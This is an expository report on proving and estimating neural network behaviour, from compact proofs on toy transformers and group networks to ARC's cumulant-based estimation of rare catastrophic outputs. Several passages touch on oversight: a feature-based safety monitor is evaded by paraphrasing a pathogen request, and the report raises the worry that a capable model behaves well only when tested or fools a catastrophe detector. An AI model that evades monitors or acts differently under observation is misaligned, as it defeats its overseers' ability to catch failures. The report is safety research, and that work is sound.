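Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes a network's weights and computes a number, b. The second is a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Researchers write this argument once, then run the program on a particular network to complete the proof. The number of arithmetic operations in that run measures how much computation the proof takes, and b divided by the true accuracy measures how tight it is.

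A program that always outputs 0 as a lower bound on a network's accuracy is never wrong and takes almost no computation, but the bound is uninformative. Brute force, which means running the network on every possible input, gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation of the network should make it possible to prove a bound above 0 with less computation than brute force. For example, if the weights show that a network ignores the order of the four numbers it receives, checking one ordering is enough to cover all 24.

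The prover has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would do the most damage. A researcher therefore can't raise the score by choosing a less damaging ablation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test for any causal explanation, because it quantifies both accuracy and simplicity.

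### The largest of four numbers

The test case was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, and the network has 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. They reverse-engineered one and then confirmed that the rest worked the same way.

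The head divides its attention among the four numbers. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, almost regardless of their order or which number comes last. In the sequence 40, 40, 41, 40, the 41 gets 3.4 units of attention and the three 40s get 3 between them, so the 41 receives 53 per cent. The output part of the head then raises each number's score in proportion to the attention it received. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only if all four are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

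So far this is the same kind of explanation as the one for the name circuit. To turn it into a proof, Gross and colleagues first used the fact that a head's output is a weighted average of what the individual numbers contribute, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. For example, if the network is right on the sequences 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10, it must also be right on 50, 20, 30, 10. The program only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. It also assumes the worst order each time and reuses intermediate results. These steps reduce the computation by a factor of about four million, and the program could still guarantee 95.3 per cent accuracy on average.

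Attention grows with size, so numbers well below the largest get very little of it. The program can therefore also save work by grouping those numbers and assuming the worst one every time. Finally, the table of attention from each number to every other is nearly a single pattern, "bigger gets more", which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The program can keep that pattern and bound the rest.

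| Strategy | What it uses | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | A head averages over the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Much smaller numbers get little attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken separately | The same | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | The attention table is nearly one pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
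| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cheaper bound on what is left over | 2 million | 31.6% |

The two sub-cubic rows show how much depends on the prover's skill. Suppose two parts of the network contribute to the right answer's lead. If the largest number is 10, they contribute 0 and 9, and if it is 60, they contribute 8 and 1. The total is 9 either way. But adding each part's separate worst case gives 0 + 1 = 1, which assumes that the largest number is 10 and 60 at once. Gross and colleagues avoided most of this loss by moving the part of one contribution that depends on the largest number into the other before looking for the worst case. This doubled the bound without any new insight into the network.

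They tried 102 strategies. To measure how much understanding each one used, they counted the quantities that someone would still have to find out by observation if the explanation were true. Brute force leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the proofs that need the least computation between 4,000 and 8,000. The link between more understanding and less computation is partly built in, since a strategy that lumps inputs together has fewer cases to check and fewer quantities left open. A comparison between networks is more convincing. With the strategy fixed, networks whose attention tables were closer to a single pattern got tighter bounds, so a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee for the same amount of computation. For one type of strategy, closeness to a single pattern accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

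### Small errors that add up

No explanation of a trained network is exact, so the prover has to account for the error it leaves. Suppose 100 small errors each shift a score up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, most of the errors cancel and the total shift is typically about 0.1. But a prover who can't rule out that all the errors go in the same direction has to allow for a total shift of 1.

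Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even in a network with one layer. The attention table is the product of several matrices. When they approximated each matrix by its main pattern, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became trivial. Something similar happened with the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through the attention head. This path contributes almost nothing, but with a crude bound on its leftover part, the program could guarantee correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

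They call such errors "structureless" because no known pattern in them explains why they cancel. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. If so, a person could understand everything worth understanding about a network and still be unable to prove much about it.

### Adding on a clock

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a network with an MLP. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Nanda and others had found that small transformers do this by placing the numbers around a circle. In one version of the algorithm, known as "pizza", the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. The midpoint lies at half the sum of their angles, so the MLP has to double the angle. Researchers' only evidence that it did so came from running it on every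 input.

Yip and colleagues explain the doubling as numerical integration, the school method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each of the 512 neurons supplies one rectangle. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area under the curve is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The network uses a handful of values of k and adds up the results.

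They could then bound the error from the positions and widths of the rectangles, without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. For the four values of k in their main network, the proved upper bounds on the error ranged from 48 to 70 per cent. These bounds are informative because they are below 100 per cent, but the true errors were only 3 to 5 per cent. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers had no way to prove how much without a lot of computation.

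The account also fits many other networks. The researchers trained 151, and in 100 of them every neuron matched the account in the most basic respect, having the same k in its input and output. Among those 100, the actual errors were below 10 per cent in 82 per cent of cases. The median proved bound in these cases was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive bound.

The work also explained why the network's scores were not weaker for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of such a pair is near the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the pizza algorithm should give weak answers. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond to a second frequency, twice the first, which compensates in exactly those cases.

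### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

Adding on a clock is an example of a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is S5, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles as input and output the equivalent single shuffle. There are 14,400 possible inputs, counting the order of the two shuffles.

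*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. The simplest useful one assigns 1 to even shuffles, which are made of an even number of swaps, and −1 to odd ones. Two odd shuffles combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer, giving the correct answer the highest score.

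A theorem guarantees that this algorithm works. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that whether trained networks use it is an empirical question. Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence that their networks did. In their main network, the even-odd and standard representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the 120 output scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the standard matrix of the answer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing what their account treated as noise did not hurt performance.

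Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron sorted the shuffles into bins, called cosets, and gave nearly the same value to every shuffle in a bin. Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 1 to place 5. The shuffle applied first moves the card to some middle place, and the neuron gives this shuffle a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on that place. It gives the other shuffle −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on which place that shuffle moves to place 5. The two values add to zero exactly when the middle places match. Together, the 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, identify the combined shuffle.

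Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks by altering them in targeted ways. Flipping the sign of one input's values reduced accuracy to 0, but flipping the signs for both inputs left it at 100 per cent, since the values still cancelled. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, so that a neuron would respond to every mismatch instead of about half, the networks' loss improved, which nothing in the matrix account predicts. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the trivial case of 1 and −1, and they argued that most of the earlier evidence was equally consistent with cosets.

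Two studies of the same small network illustrate the storytelling complaint well. Both teams were careful and had every weight and every possible input available. Each gave its own detailed algorithm, supported it with ablations and concluded that the network used it.

### Turning the accounts into proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In the standard representation, the 4 × 4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors, just as a shuffle rearranges five cards. Each neuron's weights measure where a shuffle sends one of these vectors. The vector can go to only five places, so the shuffles fall into bins, as Stander and colleagues saw. The measurement uses entries of the matrices, which is why the representations show up too, as Chughtai and colleagues saw. Neither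 earlier account had specified how the neurons fit together. They come in sets that cover every pair of vectors, 25 in this case, and Wu and colleagues' argument that the right answer scores highest depends on having a full set.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues label each neuron with its representation and its set of vectors. A program uses the labels to build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that a single run checks it on all 14,400 pairs. The program then computes how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 in the ideal network. If the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program counts that pair as unproved.

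Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of them, and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. A program based on the coset account gave an accuracy bound of 0 per cent for every network. The researchers could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either, because it treats the multiplication step as a black box.

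Many of the failures showed that the explanation was false for those networks. In some, a vector that should have been the same throughout a set of neurons varied from one neuron to the next. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. All of these networks still fitted the descriptions of individual neurons in both earlier papers. Among the 55 per cent of networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

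### What a proof does to a story

This case shows that a proof can answer the storytelling complaint. The program's bound is valid whatever labels it is given, so nobody can get a high bound by overstating what they know. If the labels are wrong, the ideal network differs from the real one, the allowance for error grows and the bound falls. An explanation that only matches the network's outputs won't get a high bound, because the program compares the explanation with the network's weights. Anyone with the weights and the labels can rerun the program.

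Causal interventions were a weaker test here. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and got results in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the account, but passing them was not strong evidence for it.

But a poor bound doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues had to translate the coset account into a program themselves, and they had a rival account to promote. They accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. This can matter a lot, since one algebraic trick doubled the bound for the largest-of-four network. Even a tight bound shows only that an explanation is close enough to the weights to support the guarantee. Another explanation might support it equally well, so non-identifiability remains.

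The better reason to prefer the new account is that it explains what the other two had observed, as well as a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and networks learned the standard one much more often than the other. In Wu and colleagues' account, a complete set needs 25 neurons for the standard one and 100 for the other. The order of how often networks learn all the representations matches their ranking by the size of their smallest sets of vectors, but not their ranking by the size of their matrices.

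Later papers build on this work. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which constructs networks for combining longer sequences of operations, credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts and finds that a property of its own construction is essentially equivalent to their main claim. Both it and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyse how the representations emerge during training. But the representations a particular network learns still vary with the random seed, and researchers have to inspect the trained network to identify them.

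### A saving of a second and a half

The complaint that the mathematics is of no practical use is harder to answer. On S5, the proof took about a second and a half less than brute force and gave a weaker guarantee. Gross and colleagues used sequences of four numbers in their main experiments because brute force was not feasible for longer ones, so they already knew the exact accuracy of those 151 networks. They also acknowledge that the proofs gave no new kind of insight into the network.

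A defender can point out that brute force needs increasingly more computation than the proofs as the problem gets larger. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, far too many to try, while the computation for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the sequence length. The method carried over to 604 further networks trained on sequences of other lengths. For group networks, the advantage over brute force grows in proportion to the number of elements in the group. The smallest cases are a fair test of whether the method works because the researchers can check the answer.

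Language models differ from small networks in ways that these trends do not capture. A typical vocabulary has at least 50,000 tokens, and the cube of 50,000 is 125 trillion. Language models also have many more layers in which errors can compound. Until recently, researchers also had to write the argument by hand for each type of network and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the last obstacle with a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on. A crosscoder is like an SAE but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The proof bounds the error layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the previous error multiplied by the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference, plus any new error from that layer. If each layer could triple a difference, an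 initial error of 0.01 could reach 590 after ten layers.

The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with about 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The bound was non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Automating the argument did not make the errors smaller.

The attempt did have a useful by-product. One of the error terms measures how much features interfere with each other inside a neuron, and the researchers used it as a penalty when training new crosscoders. When they then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token, crosscoders trained with the penalty preserved about 60 per cent of the MLP layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent without it. Crosscoders trained this way are easier to analyse, even if nobody completes the proof.

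### What the theorem would be about

Even a proof that takes little compute and gives a tight bound needs a precise statement to prove. Gross and colleagues' method works for any property that someone can write as a formula, together with a description of the inputs. "Outputs the largest of four numbers drawn at random" is easy to write this way, but nobody has a formula for "gives honest advice" or "never helps anyone make a weapon".

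One can write a formula for how well a model predicts text in a fixed dataset, the kind of property the crosscoder proof concerns. But a model can predict text well and still be dangerous. Running the model on the whole dataset also proves exactly how well it predicts that text, and developers already have the compute to do this. A shorter proof would be most useful when there are too many inputs to run, such as everything users might type, but those inputs are also hard to describe formally.

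Two groups avoided part of this difficulty in 2026 by proving that an explanation agrees with the network, which doesn't require a definition of good behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) did this for circuits in small image classifiers. The researchers gave the same input to the circuit and the full network, and used a verifier, software that bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. The verifier checked whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set amount when the pixels changed slightly. Circuits found by an ordinary search passed this test only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. Running the verifier at each step of the search guaranteed that every circuit passed. The resulting circuits were only slightly larger, but the search took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

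Hadad and colleagues also used the verifier on the ablation problem that Miller and colleagues had found in the name circuit. They required the circuit to work for every combination of values that the rest of the network could take over a region of inputs, instead of setting those values to zero or to an average. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard 33 to 63 per cent of the time. With this test, a researcher studying networks of this size no longer has to defend one choice of ablation over another. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

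*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) extends to GPT-2 and other open language models. It studies SAEs and also transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using readable features. Its motivating example is a safety monitor that uses features to decide whether to block a request. The strongest features in the original request concern growing a pathogen. After a slight paraphrase, the strongest ones concern workplace culture, so the monitor would let the request through.

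For each test sentence, they built a region meant to contain the activations for its variants with synonyms, and computed the largest possible gap between the SAE and the model. In layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved that the SAE's reconstruction was typically off by less than 1 in every coordinate. This is a guarantee about a real language model, but a weak one, since the synonyms could shift the activations by about as much. The gap was larger in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the increase was not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

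Ladner and Althoff then retrained an SAE from layer 6 using the verifier's bounds, which reduced the proved gap by about 90 per cent. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features when words were replaced with synonyms. GPT-2's own sensitivity may partly explain this, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21 per cent of the time.

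The proof also does not cover the whole path from the sentence to the features, because verifiers cannot yet follow a region of inputs through all of GPT-2. The researchers instead built a new region at each layer from activations they had observed there, so a variant of the sentence that they had not tried could fall outside those regions. The synonym dictionary only approximates sameness of meaning, so a safety engineer could not rely on the guarantee against someone who rephrases a request more freely than the dictionary allows.

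These results weaken the uselessness complaint in one respect. A developer who plans to monitor a model by reading its features would want to know that replacing a word with a synonym can change them, and the bounds measure how far the SAE can differ from the model. But that guarantee is about the explanation, and nobody has yet used an explanation to prove something worth knowing about the behaviour of a whole language model. The main technical reason is that errors compound. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, had already proposed this in 2022.

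## Estimating a network's average output without running it

A proof has to cover the case where all the small errors go in the same direction, but someone who only wants a good estimate can assume that most of them cancel. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) try to estimate a whole network's average output in this way, from its weights and without running it. They aim to be at least as accurate as they would be by running the network, using the same amount of computation.

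### Failures too rare to sample

Developers can estimate how often a model does something terrible by running it many times and counting, but they can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails once in 100 million requests. A developer who tests it on 10,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a failure. If users then send a billion requests a day, the model will fail about ten times a day. Training can miss the failure too, because gradient descent adjusts the weights only in response to examples, and the examples might not include it. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) raises another worry, that a highly intelligent system may not fall for test cases designed to tempt it.

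*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes how a better estimate would help. A developer builds a "catastrophe detector", a program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output is the probability of a catastrophe, so a method for estimating average outputs would estimate that probability, and the developer could train the model to reduce it. The scheme also needs a detector that a clever model can't fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

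In their example, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds in about one run in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but three million runs are enough to measure the conditions one at a time. But if the conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Three million runs might not show whether the conditions are independent, so the researcher has to learn that from the structure of the network.

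### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, whatever one can estimate by running the network on random inputs, one can estimate at least as well by reasoning from that structure, with the same amount of computation.

The formal version concerns a network M with weights θ. It takes a random input x and a second random input c, the "context", which sets the question. The principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which the following hold at every ε > 0:

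- **Cost.** G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- **Accuracy.** E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- **Method.** G is "mechanistic".

Here E is an average and Var a variance, over whichever input the subscript names. G has to match the accuracy of sampling with 1/ε² samples, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples. The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error of that sampling. The context prevents π from simply containing the answer, because the same explanation has to work for many different questions.

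The third condition excludes sampling, but nobody has defined it precisely. Winer (2026) acknowledges this in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* and offers a working rule, never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an estimator's explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on all of the 100 inputs the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, so if there are 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, its estimate is still practically 0. If the network returns 1 on every input, ARC's researchers think there must be a short reason, and the explanation has to include it.

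The purpose of this rule, which can look perverse at first, is to give a model no credit for behaving well whenever somebody is checking.

The argument for the principle is that a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49, where a naive calculation gives 0.5. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs and so are correlated, in which case the explanation can include the correlation. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output and that, by luck, 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations with a tenth of the computation that sampling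 needs.

Unlike the other explanations in this report, ARC's don't have to make sense to a person. Only an algorithm uses them, so they can be as long and unreadable as the network itself. This removes one source of the storytelling complaint, because nobody can be won over by a good story. An explanation is scored by how far the resulting number is from the truth.

### One unit by hand

The smallest example is a single ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z). If z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's average output is

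∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

This is exact and takes one line. The error from sampling depends on the variance of the output. The average squared output is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341 and the standard deviation is 0.584. The typical error after 10,000 samples is 0.584/√10,000, or about 0.006. Making it ten times smaller takes a million samples.

A similar formula works for a normal input with any mean and variance. Since a weighted sum of normal variables is also normal, this formula gives the exact average for every neuron in the first layer of a network with normal inputs. This reasoning fails in the second layer, whose inputs are ReLU outputs and so are not normal.

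### Carrying cumulants from layer to layer

Suppose a second-layer neuron subtracts one first-layer activation from another and applies a ReLU to the result. Both activations average 0.399. If both are max(0, z), the difference is always 0, and so is the output. If the first is max(0, z) and the one subtracted from it is max(0, −z), the difference is z, and the output averages 0.399. The first-layer averages are the same in both cases, so to find the average output we also need to know how the first-layer activations vary together.

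Even knowing the mean and variance of a total may not be enough to estimate its average after a ReLU. A total that equals 3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 otherwise has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal. But its average after a ReLU is 0.3 instead of 0.399, because its distribution is lopsided.

Cumulants are a sequence of statistics that describe such facts. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure lopsidedness, including relationships among three neurons that don't show up in any pair. For a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal. The third cumulant of the lopsided total above is about 2.67.

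Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, carries these statistics through the network:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. For standard normal inputs, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
2. Update them for the layer's weights. This step is exact. For example, the variance of 2a − b is four times the variance of a, plus the variance of b, minus four times their covariance. Third-order cumulants work the same way, with three weights multiplied together instead of two.
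3. Update them for the ReLU. This step is approximate. The method replaces the ReLU with a sum of polynomials chosen to fit well when the input is normal, which turns each new cumulant into a sum of products of the old ones. It drops cumulants above some order K.
4. Repeat for each layer. The first-order cumulants at the end are the estimate.

The third step shows why the approximation improves with width. If two inputs are standard normal with covariance c, the covariance after the ReLUs is c/4 + c²/(4π) plus smaller terms. In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, which is 0.0625 for n = 256. The first term alone gives about 98 per cent of the true covariance at that width, and more in a wider network. But for a neuron paired with itself, c is 1, so the first term gives 0.25 when the true variance is 0.341, and widening the network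 doesn't reduce that error.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, deal with this by separately calculating the terms in which a neuron appears more than once. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more memory and computation. A layer of width 256 has 65,536 pairs of neurons, about 17 million triples and over 4 billion quadruples. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest-order cumulants, which saves a factor of about n, the width, when that order is three or more.

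### What the method achieves on random networks

Wu and colleagues studied stand-alone MLPs with random weights and standard normal inputs. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy when the network is wide enough and the required accuracy high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

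The tests covered widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. The true averages came from 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 and equal computation, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with 4. With 8 layers, the method became worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 10 at most. These comparisons measure computation by counting arithmetic operations. The advantage in seconds is different, because much of the current code's running time goes on small operations that barely affect the count.

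The rare-event test is closer to ARC's purpose. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, making the average output a small probability. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling usually finds no events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, and when it does find one, it overestimates the probability so badly that always guessing zero would be more accurate on average. The cumulant method was typically within 30 per cent of the right answer for events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, and it still beat the alternatives for events almost 10,000 times rarer.

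This method beats the simplest existing one with the same amount of compute, a standard that most interpretability research does not meet. But nobody needs to know the average output of a random network. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) presents the result as part of the "base case" of an argument by induction, because every network is random before training. He expects the "inductive step", which would follow the network through training, to be much harder.

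Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the small network's weights were no longer random once training began.

### A contest that sampling won at first

In June 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling. Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

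AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, explains why cumulants did badly. An error in the estimated means barely shrinks from one layer to the next, so errors accumulate over the 32 layers. The gain from ARC's own third-order method fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory on a 122-gigabyte machine.

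The survey also gives reasons not to judge an explanation only by its accuracy. One contestant took the second-order method, which ignores lopsidedness, and multiplied its answers by 0.992. This cut the squared error to about a third, matching the third-order method with a five-hundredth of the computation, but nobody has derived 0.992 from the mathematics. Others found that errors in different layers partly cancel, so correcting some of them could make the final answer worse.

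For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which they said was to make cumulant methods more competitive. This change had the intended effect. *Everything we tried*, a write-up by 504aldo, a one-person team ranked about tenth, reports scores roughly 200 times better than sampling's. Second-order cumulants alone gave a typical error of about 0.002. Adding the third order and a low-compute approximation to part of the fourth reduced it to about 0.00015. The language model Claude wrote all the code, under 504aldo's direction.

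One could say that ARC moved the goalposts, but the change also tests a prediction. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error depends on the number of layers divided by the width, raised to the power K. That ratio puts the results in roughly the right order:

| Width | Hidden layers | Layers / width | Cumulant methods against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better (Wu and colleagues) |
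| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times better (Wu and colleagues) |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | About 200 times better, with an improved algorithm (504aldo) |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse once fourth-order cumulants are included (Wu and colleagues) |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Worse (*A technique census of Phase 1*) |

504aldo's figure comes from the public leaderboard, but the prizes depend on a re-run with networks that no contestant has seen. Phase 1 doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle is only that a good estimator exists, and contestants had about six weeks to look for one. It does show that the base case is unfinished for deep networks, even random ones.

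### A counterexample from an OpenAI model

ARC's researchers had also been working on a stronger conjecture, that reasoning from structure can always beat sampling by at least a little. The squared error of sampling after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … add up to a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Under the conjecture, there is always a mechanistic estimator whose total squared error is finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. They had found such estimators for several problems, including the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula.

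On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. Strictly, it disproves a closely related conjecture about the number of queries an estimator needs, and extending the result to computation may require a standard kind of hardness assumption. They regard the counterexample as a fundamental obstacle, not a loophole in the wording. Their work had taken about a person-year, and they were about to publish when the counterexample arrived. They now call the effort a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, saying they should have expected that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a formally stated problem.

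The matching sampling principle survives, and Hilton and colleagues say they are only slightly less confident in it. But without the word "mechanistic" the principle is trivially true, because sampling matches itself, so its content depends entirely on a word that nobody has defined. They wanted the stronger conjecture because it offered a way around this problem. ARC could have searched for estimators that beat sampling, which is a purely formal property, and hoped that they would turn out to be mechanistic. Even that hope was shaky, because quasi-Monte Carlo often beats sampling in the same way and isn't mechanistic.

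The storytelling complaint therefore applies to some parts of ARC's work more than others. Anyone can check a particular estimator against a large sample, and the stronger conjecture was precise enough for a machine to refute. The programme's guiding principle is much harder to refute, because a defender and a critic could disagree about whether a given estimator counts.

### The network with 432 weights

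Random networks contain no learned algorithm, so trained networks are a harder test of ARC's methods. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a collection of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest that its researchers studied at length has 432 weights, and they did not fully understand it. These results make Hilton's pessimism about Cammarata's essay more concrete.

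The network with 432 weights receives ten numbers and has to output the position of the second largest. It is recurrent, meaning it processes the numbers one at a time and uses the same weights at every step to update 16 hidden neurons. Sixteen weights connect the input to those neurons, 256 connect the neurons to one another, and 160 connect the neurons to the ten possible answers.

ARC's standard for full understanding is strict enough that a researcher could describe every neuron correctly and still not meet it. It measures how surprising the network's accuracy still is once someone has the explanation. If a network gets ten yes-or-no questions right and the explanation doesn't account for this, that leaves 10 bits of surprise, the same as ten coin tosses all landing heads. The total also includes the surprise of any coincidence the explanation relies on. Understanding is full when the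 total is no larger than the amount of selection that went into finding the weights.

The easier standard is to match sampling, and Hilton writes that doing so on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be "a major research breakthrough". Sampling is hard to match here because it is fast and accurate. Running the network with 432 weights 10,000 times takes about 30 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. If the network's accuracy were 95 per cent, those runs would measure it to within about 0.2 percentage points. The compact proofs for the largest-of-four networks, which have far more weights, were typically off by several points.

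Hilton argues that researchers with ambitious aims have spent too much effort on partially understanding enormous models and too little on completely understanding slightly complex ones. If nobody can explain a few hundred weights, a complete explanation of a language model is presumably a long way off. Partial explanations can still have value, since a circuit or a probe can be right about one behaviour even when the rest of the network is not understood.

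### From random networks to trained ones

Winer describes how ARC hopes to apply this work to a powerful AI system. Researchers would watch the training process and detect structure as it appears in the weights. They would use that structure to write an explanation for an estimator, use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to make that probability small.

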